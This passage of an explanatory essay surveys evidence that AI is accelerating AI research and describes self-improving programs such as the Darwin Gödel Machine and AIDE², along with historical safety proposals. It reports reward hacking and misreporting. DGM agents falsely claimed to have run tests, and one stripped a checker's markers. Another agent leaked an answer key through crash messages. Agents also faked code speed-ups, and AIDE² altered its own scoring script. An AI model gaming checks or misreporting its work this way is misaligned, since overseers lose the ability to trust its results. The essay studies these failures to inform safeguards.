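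A more direct test would give people different AI models and the same research task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method avoids most of the problems with surveys and measures how much a better model adds to research, one of the quantities that k depends on. But METR tried only one task, and it had an easily measured goal.

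### Work that is hard to check

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Earlier measurements had shown time horizons doubling about every four months. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. But a model still fails half of the tasks at the length of its time horizon, and a laboratory that couldn't tell which ones it had failed would have to check them all.

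The same research included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, as its own researchers do, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

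Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and running pilot experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

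An error like that could do more harm in a research loop than a crash, because the loop would keep running and build on the false result. Meeting 65 percent of the requirements is also worth much less than 65 percent of an employee, because somebody has to find the mistake, which may take nearly as long as doing the experiment.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A model can therefore lead such an index and still fall short of an employee at real work, which is a problem for anyone who uses one to measure acceleration, as METR had to.

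Epoch mostly does research about AI, and writing reports and designing charts matter more there than in a laboratory that trains models. A model could fail at Epoch's tasks and still speed up training considerably. But once a model can do a task well enough, the way people work can change quickly. Epoch removed one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and its staff now leave part of that work to AI.

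Anthropic has tried to measure models' research judgement on its own projects. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models have become better at catching mistakes, but a laboratory that always let them overrule its researchers would lose many good decisions.

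OpenAI's records show that people still direct its research. Its agents do more of every kind of research work than they did in January 2026, but high-level planning remains a tiny share of their output. They also needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

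These gaps slow the loop but may not stop it, because each slow step gives somebody an ordinary reason to automate it. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has an automated reviewer check each change before merging. A test on the bugs behind past incidents with its chatbot's website found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

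### How much of this was an accident

People foresaw the general course of events well in advance. I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1965. In 2019, Drexler described something much closer to the present arrangement, in which companies automate AI research one task at a time. Researchers who had read Drexler then would have had little reason to be surprised when nobody attended office hours in 2026.

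The speed surprised even some people who study the subject full time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected it because the companies had been warning about it. That may be unfair to METR, since companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate its effects. Misjudging when AI research will speed up can matter as much as misjudging whether it will, if people have not finished their safeguards by then.

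OpenAI cannot call the automation of part of its own work unintended. Its 2018 charter committed it to work towards highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which includes AI research. The charter does not show that the people who built Codex saw code completion as the route to such systems. Some of them may only have wanted a better programming tool.

Commercial success would probably have pushed in the same direction without any such ambition. Programmers will pay for tools that save them time, and it is unusually easy to train models to write better code, because a computer can check whether the code works. Even a company that wanted only to sell coding software would have found its own engineers using it to build the next model. Anthropic does not reward its staff for writing more lines of code, and attributes the increase to their use of AI.

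Sales also pay for the other main ingredient, computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. A customer who subscribes to a coding agent to finish a website therefore helps, very slightly, to buy the chips for the agent's successor, probably without intending to.

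The laboratories now pursue the loop openly. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a target of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants the automated researcher to make "iterative improvements" under human supervision, but says it should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI.

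Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown as the company published its figures. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, and expects it would join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Pachocki and Anthropic both treat further acceleration as a choice companies are making under competitive pressure, which is a different problem from a self-improvement loop that nobody noticed.

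The word "accident" fits the people outside these companies better. Google's translation researchers supplied the most important component and hoped others would use it widely, but they had no evident plan to automate AI research. Codex learned to code from work that programmers had put on GitHub before 2021, and most of them could hardly have imagined that use. OpenAI could have left out any one of the 54 million repositories without noticing, so warning a single programmer would not have changed the result.

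## Programs that search for better AI designs

A small team can't afford to train a leading language model, but it can rent one and have it rewrite AI code. Several groups have published programs that do this, some short enough to read in an afternoon. If one of these programs could keep improving itself, someone outside the largest laboratories might start RSI cheaply and unintentionally.

Nearly all of these programs follow the same procedure. A model proposes a change to a piece of code, a computer runs the changed version, and an automatic test scores it. The search keeps the change if the score is good enough, discards it if not, and starts again. EURISKO designed its fleets in much the same way. The systems differ mainly in what their designers allow them to change.

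### Neural architecture search

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used this procedure to design neural networks. In their method, neural architecture search, a small network called the controller generated the specification of another network layer by layer, including settings such as the number and size of the filters in each layer. Software then trained that network, tested it on new images, and used the score to make the controller more likely to repeat good choices. One search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics chips. The best one had an error rate of 3.65 percent on a standard collection of small photographs, about as good as the best networks people had designed.

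The search did not become recursive, because the networks it designed recognised photographs and could not help design other networks. Zoph and Le came closer when they had the controller design a component for networks that process text. The controller was itself roughly that type of network, so they could have rebuilt it with the component it had designed. But it would still have been choosing from the same options, which people had written. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) see this as a general limit of such methods, because people have to design the space that the program searches. Hardware was another limit, since the search used 800 graphics chips and few groups outside the largest companies had that many available.

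### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes as code instead of choosing from a list of options. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other code. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some earlier programs from its database and prompts it for a modification. It runs the modified program and adds it to the database if it works and scores well. The database also keeps some variety so the search doesn't get stuck on small variations of one program.

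One piece of low-level code that AlphaEvolve improved multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses to propose changes. DeepMind reported that the new version ran 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. These figures imply that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 percent. Speeding up the training of the models it relies on is the kind of feedback that recursive self-improvement requires, but a 1 percent reduction in training time does very little to help AlphaEvolve find its next improvement.

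AlphaEvolve never changes the evaluator, and people found that writing a good one took much of the effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar experience with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in error between a simple probe and the best possible one. To achieve this, the researchers had to do a small run, work out why the results were worse on fresh data, fix the problem, and then deal with new bottlenecks in a larger run.

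DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but before the end of 2025 a programmer had published an open-source equivalent called OpenEvolve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a system in which a coding agent searches for better versions of itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues tested changes on benchmarks instead.

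The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the DGM picked an agent from its archive. That agent read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The DGM was more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but it could pick any agent in the archive, because agents with mediocre scores sometimes have high-scoring descendants.

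The language model inside the agents and the rules for picking parents stayed the same. The agents' success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents wrote themselves better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs, and started comparing several solutions before choosing one. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, which a university group or a small company could afford.

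### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, which consists of a page of plain-English instructions and about 630 lines of code for training a small language model. A commercial coding agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model has become better at predicting text. The instructions tell the agent not to change the test or the time limit.

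According to *Your AI Can Improve Itself*, Karpathy left the program running on one graphics chip for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Renting a chip at about $3 an hour, this would cost roughly $150, plus the fees for the coding agent. About 97 percent of the experiments produced no improvement, but that hardly matters when each takes five minutes and runs without supervision. Karpathy reported that the improvements cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11 percent.

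Autoresearch improves a small model, but the commercial agent that does the research does not improve, so the system isn't recursive as it stands. It is easy to reuse as a component, though, because anyone with a training program and a number to improve can copy the setup. Shopify's chief executive tried it the same week and got a 19 percent gain from 37 experiments overnight.

### AIDE²

Weco makes a research agent called AIDE. The company dates to 2023, according to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. In July 2026 it announced AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

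In AIDE², an inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or finding a good solution to a hard optimisation puzzle. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and the grades of earlier versions, then writes a new version. AIDE² tests the new version on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget and keeps it if it beats the best version so far. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but its grade depends on a second set that it never sees.

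In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's own production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two other complete runs kept only two and four rewrites. The researchers also tried the final version on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

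| Benchmark | Starting agent | After eight days | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: puzzles from programming contests (score) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions (average percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench: research code (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

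The final version clearly beat the production agent on the programming puzzles. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance, and the weather benchmark was a single task that each agent attempted three times. It is still impressive that the final version matched two years of engineering in eight days.

The starting agent had always built on its best solution so far. The final version divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tried developing the best solution under a different strategy. It also summarised its history instead of rereading all of it, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter. It had a new rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed that rule on the benchmark runs, it had never changed a choice. They can't tell which parts of the final version matter.

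Weco calls this recursive self-improvement because each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite. But the production agent did the rewriting for all eight days. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) says an earlier system with this division of labour was not self-improving, because one agent made the improvements and a separate one received them. On that view, the run produced a better research agent but did not show whether that agent would be better at making such improvements.

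### Whether the improved program is a better improver

In a control run of the DGM, the original agent wrote every modification. That run reached 39 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 50 percent when the improved agents modified themselves. So about 11 of the 30 points that the DGM gained seem to have come from better agents writing better modifications.

This worked partly because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, so the result might not carry over to other kinds of work. The DGM also used a fixed, handwritten routine to decide what each agent should try to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into one program that could edit both.

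The researchers first used this program to predict which papers a conference had accepted and to write the rules that reward a simulated robot during training. They then took the resulting program, stopped its modifying part from changing further, and gave it an unfamiliar job: writing a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 attempts, it typically produced a grader that was right 63 percent of the time. The original modifying part made no progress in 50 attempts, typically scoring zero. Agents from a DGM that the researchers had adapted by hand to the two earlier jobs also scored about zero.

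The researchers tested which part was responsible. The evolved modifying part scored 62 percent even when it began with the original task-solving part, while the original modifying part scored 10 percent when it began with the evolved task-solving part. In the earlier runs, the program had given itself a log of which changes had worked and a memory for plans and explanations, both useful for almost any job.

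This is the clearest evidence so far that a program can get better at improving programs, but the numbers make the gain look larger than it is. The starting grader scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format, which a programmer could fix in minutes. A grader that people had already built scored 67 percent. The evolved program had a head start over the original, but when the researchers let both keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved program reached 64 percent and the original reached 61 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

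Srikanth and colleagues found a similar pattern in what they call an ignition test. They had the version of AIDE² from step 47, the evolved agent, do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps each, and had the production agent do the same from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each were too few to rule out luck, and the researchers call a conclusive test "prohibitively costly". The evolved agent had been much better at the programming puzzles and the weather task, but this did not clearly make it better at improving research agents.

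Two other projects try more directly to improve the part that makes the improvements. In *AEvo*, a second agent studies past attempts and edits the procedure that generates new ones. This gave a 26 percent relative gain over the strongest rival search with the same number of attempts. The result is a good reason to make the procedure editable, but it doesn't show that the agent editing it gets better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM that judges an agent by how well its descendants do, which the agent's own score can predict poorly.

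None of these tests shows improvement that speeds up round after round. At best, one round of better improvers found the same gains sooner. Measuring the multiplication factor k would require repeating the comparison over several generations and checking whether each generation's gain over its predecessor was as large as the previous generation's gain.

### Cheating and the cost of checking

A search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep ways of cheating, as Lenat learned from EURISKO. DGM agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not. The researchers built a checker to catch these false claims and asked the DGM to reduce them. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker looked for.

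*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case from a benchmark called the Meta-Agent Challenge. An agent had to build a program to solve a task that it couldn't solve honestly. The agent deliberately built a program that crashed and revealed the answer key in its error messages. It then read the messages and submitted the answers.

Hidden scores help, because about a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² tested and rejected had beaten the current best on the scores that the agents could see. The researchers also measured how often agents cheated when speeding up code for graphics chips, a type of task that the search had never used. They counted a case as cheating if the code crashed or lost most of its apparent speed-up when they used it to train a real model. The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the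 production agent. The gap between the final and production agents is only about three cases out of 38, but the fall from the starting agent is larger, and nobody had selected agents for cheating less.

The final version of AIDE² also included a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had been crashing on every test case whenever one of them failed. The repair was sensible, but it means that the agent could affect its own scoring, and part of its higher grade may have come from the repair.

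Carefully checking proposed changes is expensive. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave several self-improving agents a series of programming tasks and counted every token, the unit of text that model providers charge for. Three of the methods checked each proposed change by rerunning earlier tasks, which took between 75 and 94 percent of the tokens they used for improvement. The researchers also tested a much simpler method, in which the model updates a short note to itself after it fails and does no checking. This method did at least as well as the other three in every comparison and used about two thirds fewer tokens overall.

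On one set of 89 tasks, an agent with no self-improvement solved 62 and used 186 million tokens. A method that rewrote the agent's control code solved 69 and used 763 million, while an agent that kept notes solved 70 and used 215 million. The comparison favours less expensive methods, because 89 tasks leave little time to recover the money spent on an improvement. A company that runs the same agent millions of times could easily recover that cost, but a small team may well get better value from an agent that keeps notes than from one that rewrites its own code.

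### How much comes from the model

All of these agents depend on a language model that somebody else trained. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much the code and techniques around a model can add. They reviewed methods such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most gains equalled more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any additional training usually cost less than 1 percent of the original. They pointed out that this low cost would make such improvements hard to govern, because so many people could make them.

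The AIDE² experiments suggest that scaffolds still matter, at least on some tasks. On the programming puzzles, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the evolved scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. Each model had $20 per run, which favours the cheaper one because it can make more attempts. On the machine-learning competitions, the evolved scaffold did not measurably improve Fable 5's results.

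A better model can also quickly overtake a better scaffold. In May 2025, a week before the DGM paper came out, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4. The company reported that the model solved 72.7 percent of SWE-bench with only a command tool and an editing tool, the same two tools the DGM's first agent had. The DGM had needed 80 rounds of self-modification to get an older Claude model to 50 percent. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact because the DGM's makers used only some of the tasks to save money.

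The next step is for the program to change the model itself. The DGM's developers imagined agents that would rewrite their own training code and train new models, but left this out because of the computing it would require. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) found a method that needs less computing. They gave a model its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its graded answers to some mathematics problems. The model could run itself up to 20 times to see what was going wrong, and it wrote code that changed the weights directly, without training.

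The experiment used four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models that anyone can download. The largest, with 27 billion weights, raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent in its best session, partly because it less often repeated itself until it ran out of space. That session took a few hours on a single graphics chip. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit as not good enough. Every session began from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and the experiment can't show whether the gains would compound.

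The smaller models did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the ones with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. An edit submitted by the 9-billion model cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. All four models had the same tools and nearly the same instructions. A scaffold that is useless with one model can therefore start to work with a better one, even if its author hasn't changed it for years. Testing a self-editing program before publishing it shows only what it can do with the models available at the time.

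### What a small team can do now

Reusable programs have made it much easier to search automatically for better AI designs. For between $150 and a few tens of thousands of dollars, a small team can run a search on any AI code with a clear score. It can start from the published code for the DGM, *Hyperagents* or autoresearch. On some tasks, the result may match what experienced engineers would take years to produce.

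These searches are also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run like the DGM's would cost about $1,400 two years later.

Most of the strongest results still depend on a frontier model at some point. AIDE² tested its candidates with Gemini 3 Flash but used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 to write them. A team could reduce this dependence by dividing the work differently. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a search in which open models did most of the work and a frontier model guided it. On a paper-reviewing task, this came close to the results of ChatGPT alone and cut the cost of the search by a factor of about 13. Nic Lane, one of the researchers, calls it "a narrow result".

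A small team can't turn its discoveries into a new frontier model. Its loop can improve a scaffold or a small model, but the model that proposes the changes improves only when a large company, or a well-funded maker of open models, releases a better one. A published search program is more likely to contribute to RSI if one of those companies runs it on its own training code, as Google did with AlphaEvolve. The company would have a commercial reason to try, because the 11 percent saving that Autoresearch found on a model costing less than $100 to train would be worth $11 million on a $100 million training run.

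## Why some developers expect slow progress, and what precautions they take

Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a 630-line program, five months after giving an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast titled "AGI is still a decade away". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Someone who expects AGI in the mid-2030s has little reason to worry that autoresearch will set off recursive self-improvement this year.

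Some developers expected slow progress long before language models existed. Because developers usually decide what to build before anyone else can object, it matters how good their reasons for this view are, and which precautions make sense even for people who accept those reasons.

### Goertzel's case for building first

Ben Goertzel ran OpenCog, an open-source project to build a cognitive architecture with general intelligence. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, helped fund its start in 2008, and Goertzel was for a while the institute's director of research. By 2010, some of the institute's supporters were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they believed its success would kill everyone. He replied in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

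Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He could not find the argument for it written down, so he put one together from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly the right ones would soon go wrong.
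- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably friendly design will probably end badly.

He found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had "very obviously demonstrated general intelligence at the level of a highly intelligent human". He also expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. If he was right, someone working on a narrow program would be unlikely to start a takeoff by surprise, because a system with obvious human-level intelligence would probably have to exist first.

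That reassurance depends on an AI's abilities rising more or less together. A self-sustaining research loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, and such a system could be mediocre at most other things. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes today's models as similarly uneven. He writes that GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. People could argue for years about whether a system like that had "very obviously" reached the level of a clever human, while it got steadily better at AI research.

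As a precaution, Goertzel proposed building and studying early systems such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would examine the systems' ethics as well as their thinking, and work towards a theory of both. Humanity could then choose to build something capable of a hard takeoff, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology. He worried more about malicious people misusing the early systems than about the systems getting out of control.

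He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. This is a good argument against waiting for a proof, but it also raises a concern about the early systems, because people had warned him about the risk of unpredictable, toddler-level systems that can edit their own code.

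In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel confirmed that the essay still reflected his basic opinion. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, shared the complaint that the institute had not set out its main positions formally. Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about half of the OpenCog design. He expected the completed system to be like an "idiot savant" child that people would have to teach about the world. That gave him another reason to expect plenty of notice.

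### Hibbard's years of warning

In *RE*, a 2003 message to the SL4 mailing list, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin also thought that the need to learn would slow progress. He expected the first really intelligent machines to be decades away, and a sharp rise in intelligence to take years or decades more. People need decades of experience to develop good judgement. He reasoned that a superintelligent machine might learn faster but might also need more experience, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

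He thought nobody was making real progress on the grounding problem, which is how to connect words to experience. In his view, a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses.

Language models have weakened both of these reasons. They learned to write software and prove theorems mostly from text, in training runs that last months. Developers can also copy a trained model, so a new machine doesn't have to learn from scratch. Hibbard's date has held up better, since more than two decades passed before AI could do a useful share of AI research.

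Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, but only once machines showed real intelligence. He thought earlier regulation would interfere with harmless experiments, and that voters would not demand it anyway. When the time came, designers would have to satisfy an agency that their machines were safe, as makers of other dangerous products do. He addressed the objection that this would let outlaw projects get ahead, arguing that having to hide their computers and staff would slow them down. His answer holds for a project that needs a data centre, but not for one that needs only a single rented chip and $150.

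Hibbard expected the greatest danger to come from large organisations. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), he predicted that individual researchers, often with good intentions, would have the breakthrough ideas and that wealthy organisations would get hold of them. The most powerful AIs would then run on the organisations' $5 billion computers rather than the researchers' $5,000 machines. A $5 billion computer seemed absurd at the time, but his prediction describes an assembly accident well.

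Hibbard was less convincing about secrecy. He thought a company might hide the first intelligent machines, but not for long, because exciting news gets out. But knowing that a system exists doesn't help a regulator much without also knowing what it can do and how quickly it is improving.

Goertzel took part in the same discussion and thought the issue depended mainly on the speed of takeoff. A soft takeoff, unlike a hard one, would leave time for regulation and careful review by other researchers. His own forecast at the time was a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

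### Yudkowsky's advice to people who disagreed with him

Yudkowsky had already advised developers who did not expect a takeoff in *Creating Friendly AI*. He used "Friendliness" to mean an AI's goodwill towards people and the design features that preserve it as the AI changes. He said a nonprofit trying to build a seed AI should include as much Friendliness as the AI could represent. A company selling software could include less. He did not want a data-mining program, for example, to dispute a chief executive's decisions about layoffs. How much the company should include depended on how intelligent its AI was and would become, how much computing power it had, and how well it could improve itself.

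For companies that thought their AI might one day exceed human intelligence, he recommended installing each structural safety feature one step before the AI needed it. One feature makes the AI treat its goals as uncertain and what its programmers tell it as evidence about the right ones. Programmers should add this before the AI can resist having its goals changed, because an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to protect them. A later feature, needed once the AI can understand its own architecture, lets it consider that its whole goal system may be badly designed.

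Yudkowsky did not think any commercial system of 2001 threatened humanity. He mainly wanted companies to avoid designs that would be hard to make safe later. For the detailed content of Friendliness, as opposed to its structure, he thought companies could do the easiest 10 percent of the work and get 90 percent of the benefit.

The "one step ahead" rule works only if somebody knows where the next step is, so a team using it can be caught out by the kind of jump that makes people worry about accidents. Yudkowsky therefore added a backup called Singularity-safing, with the motto "in case of Singularity, break glass". Before a hard takeoff becomes even remotely possible, the AI should know enough to hold off on drastic action and seek guidance if one begins.

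For primitive systems, he proposed a simpler precaution called an improvements counter. A program like EURISKO might normally make about 1,000 improvements to itself a day, such as new heuristics or better settings. The counter records how many it has made since a programmer last reviewed and approved the changes. At 10,000, the programmers get a message. At 50,000, the program stops improving itself but keeps running, and at 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down.

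The limit is fifty days' worth of improvements at the ordinary rate, so a team could take two weeks off and the program would make only about 14,000 improvements. But if the program suddenly sped up a thousandfold, it would reach the limit in about 72 minutes. Yudkowsky thought a fast program could improve a great deal in an hour, so the counter has to check the total after every improvement.

He acknowledged that the counter would miss a few enormously valuable improvements, or a program that became generally intelligent within its first 50,000 changes. A program that could edit all its own code might also mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. A more advanced AI would cooperate only if it believed that too much change without human guidance made it less likely to stay friendly, so that growth past the limit was undesirable by its own standards.

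Recent self-improving programs show the first of those gaps. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, and autoresearch kept 20 changes in two days. A limit of 50,000 changes would not have stopped either program, even if one of the changes had been decisive. A modern version of the limit would have to measure the size of each gain or require a person to approve every few changes. In an accumulation accident, there is also no single program to put a counter in.

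### Whether cheap insurance is worth buying

The 2010 LessWrong thread *Advice for AI makers* is about what to tell a programmer who is starting an AI project and will probably not achieve much. Such a programmer may reasonably think a takeoff is very unlikely. The case for precautions anyway is that there are many such programmers.

Suppose that 1,000 projects each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of accidentally starting a takeoff. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 63 percent, even though every team can truthfully say that its own project is 99.9 percent safe. If all of them adopted a precaution that prevented nine in ten accidents, the chance of at least one would fall to about 9.5 percent.

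The weak point is the word "independent". Most projects at any time use similar methods, and if those methods can't produce a takeoff, running them 1,000 times won't help. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that current methods can't take off at all, and a 10 percent chance that they can, in which case each project has a 1 percent risk. The average risk per project is still 0.1 percent, but the total is very different:

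| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per project | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one takeoff | 63% | 10% |
| The same, if every project takes the precaution | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Reduction if one project removes its own risk | 0.037 points | 0.000004 points |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection is right about the total. The objection also makes precautions by a single team look almost pointless, because if current methods can take off and 999 other teams are using them, somebody else will almost certainly have the accident. When many teams share the risk, a precaution does much more good as a standard part of a popular code library than as one programmer's habit.

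Sceptics can also point to experience. If 1,000 projects had run without a takeoff, the 10 percent suspicion in the example should drop to about 1 in 200,000. That would be strong evidence, but only about the methods those projects used. When a method changes, some of the uncertainty returns, and a method may change without the team doing anything. For example, the tools that models used to edit their own weights worked only with the largest model. A developer who last considered the risk two models ago may therefore be relying on outdated evidence.

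### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Another objection is that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can justify precautions against almost any disaster someone invents. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which would seem to justify a fairly expensive precaution. But in a field with no theory, nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, and the expected deaths differ a thousandfold between them.

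Yudkowsky compared EURISKO with the first atomic bomb. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they allegedly put the chance at three in a million. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller later wrote a paper showing that it could not happen. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the equivalent risk from EURISKO. But the physicists could settle their question by calculation. Lenat had no comparable equations, so he could have worried for years without learning whether the risk was real.

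Goertzel objected that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He also argued that delay harms people, because advanced AI might cure diseases, and that those who hold back beneficial AGI over speculative worries are "killing my grandma". Multiplying a small probability by a large number of lives can therefore support either delaying AI or developing it sooner, depending on which probability is used.

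This is a strong objection to abandoning a useful project because of a remote risk, but a much weaker one to precautions that are useful anyway. An improvements counter would be worth having even if hard takeoffs were impossible, because a program that rewrites itself shouldn't change beyond recognition overnight. It would also have alerted Lenat's team to a sudden burst of bad edits. Saved copies of earlier versions, limits on spending, and a scoring program that the AI can't alter are also worth having, whatever a developer believes about catastrophic risk.

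The probabilities in the present debate are not tiny either. Even the best-known sceptics of 2026 tend to give estimates that most people would find alarming in any other industry.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

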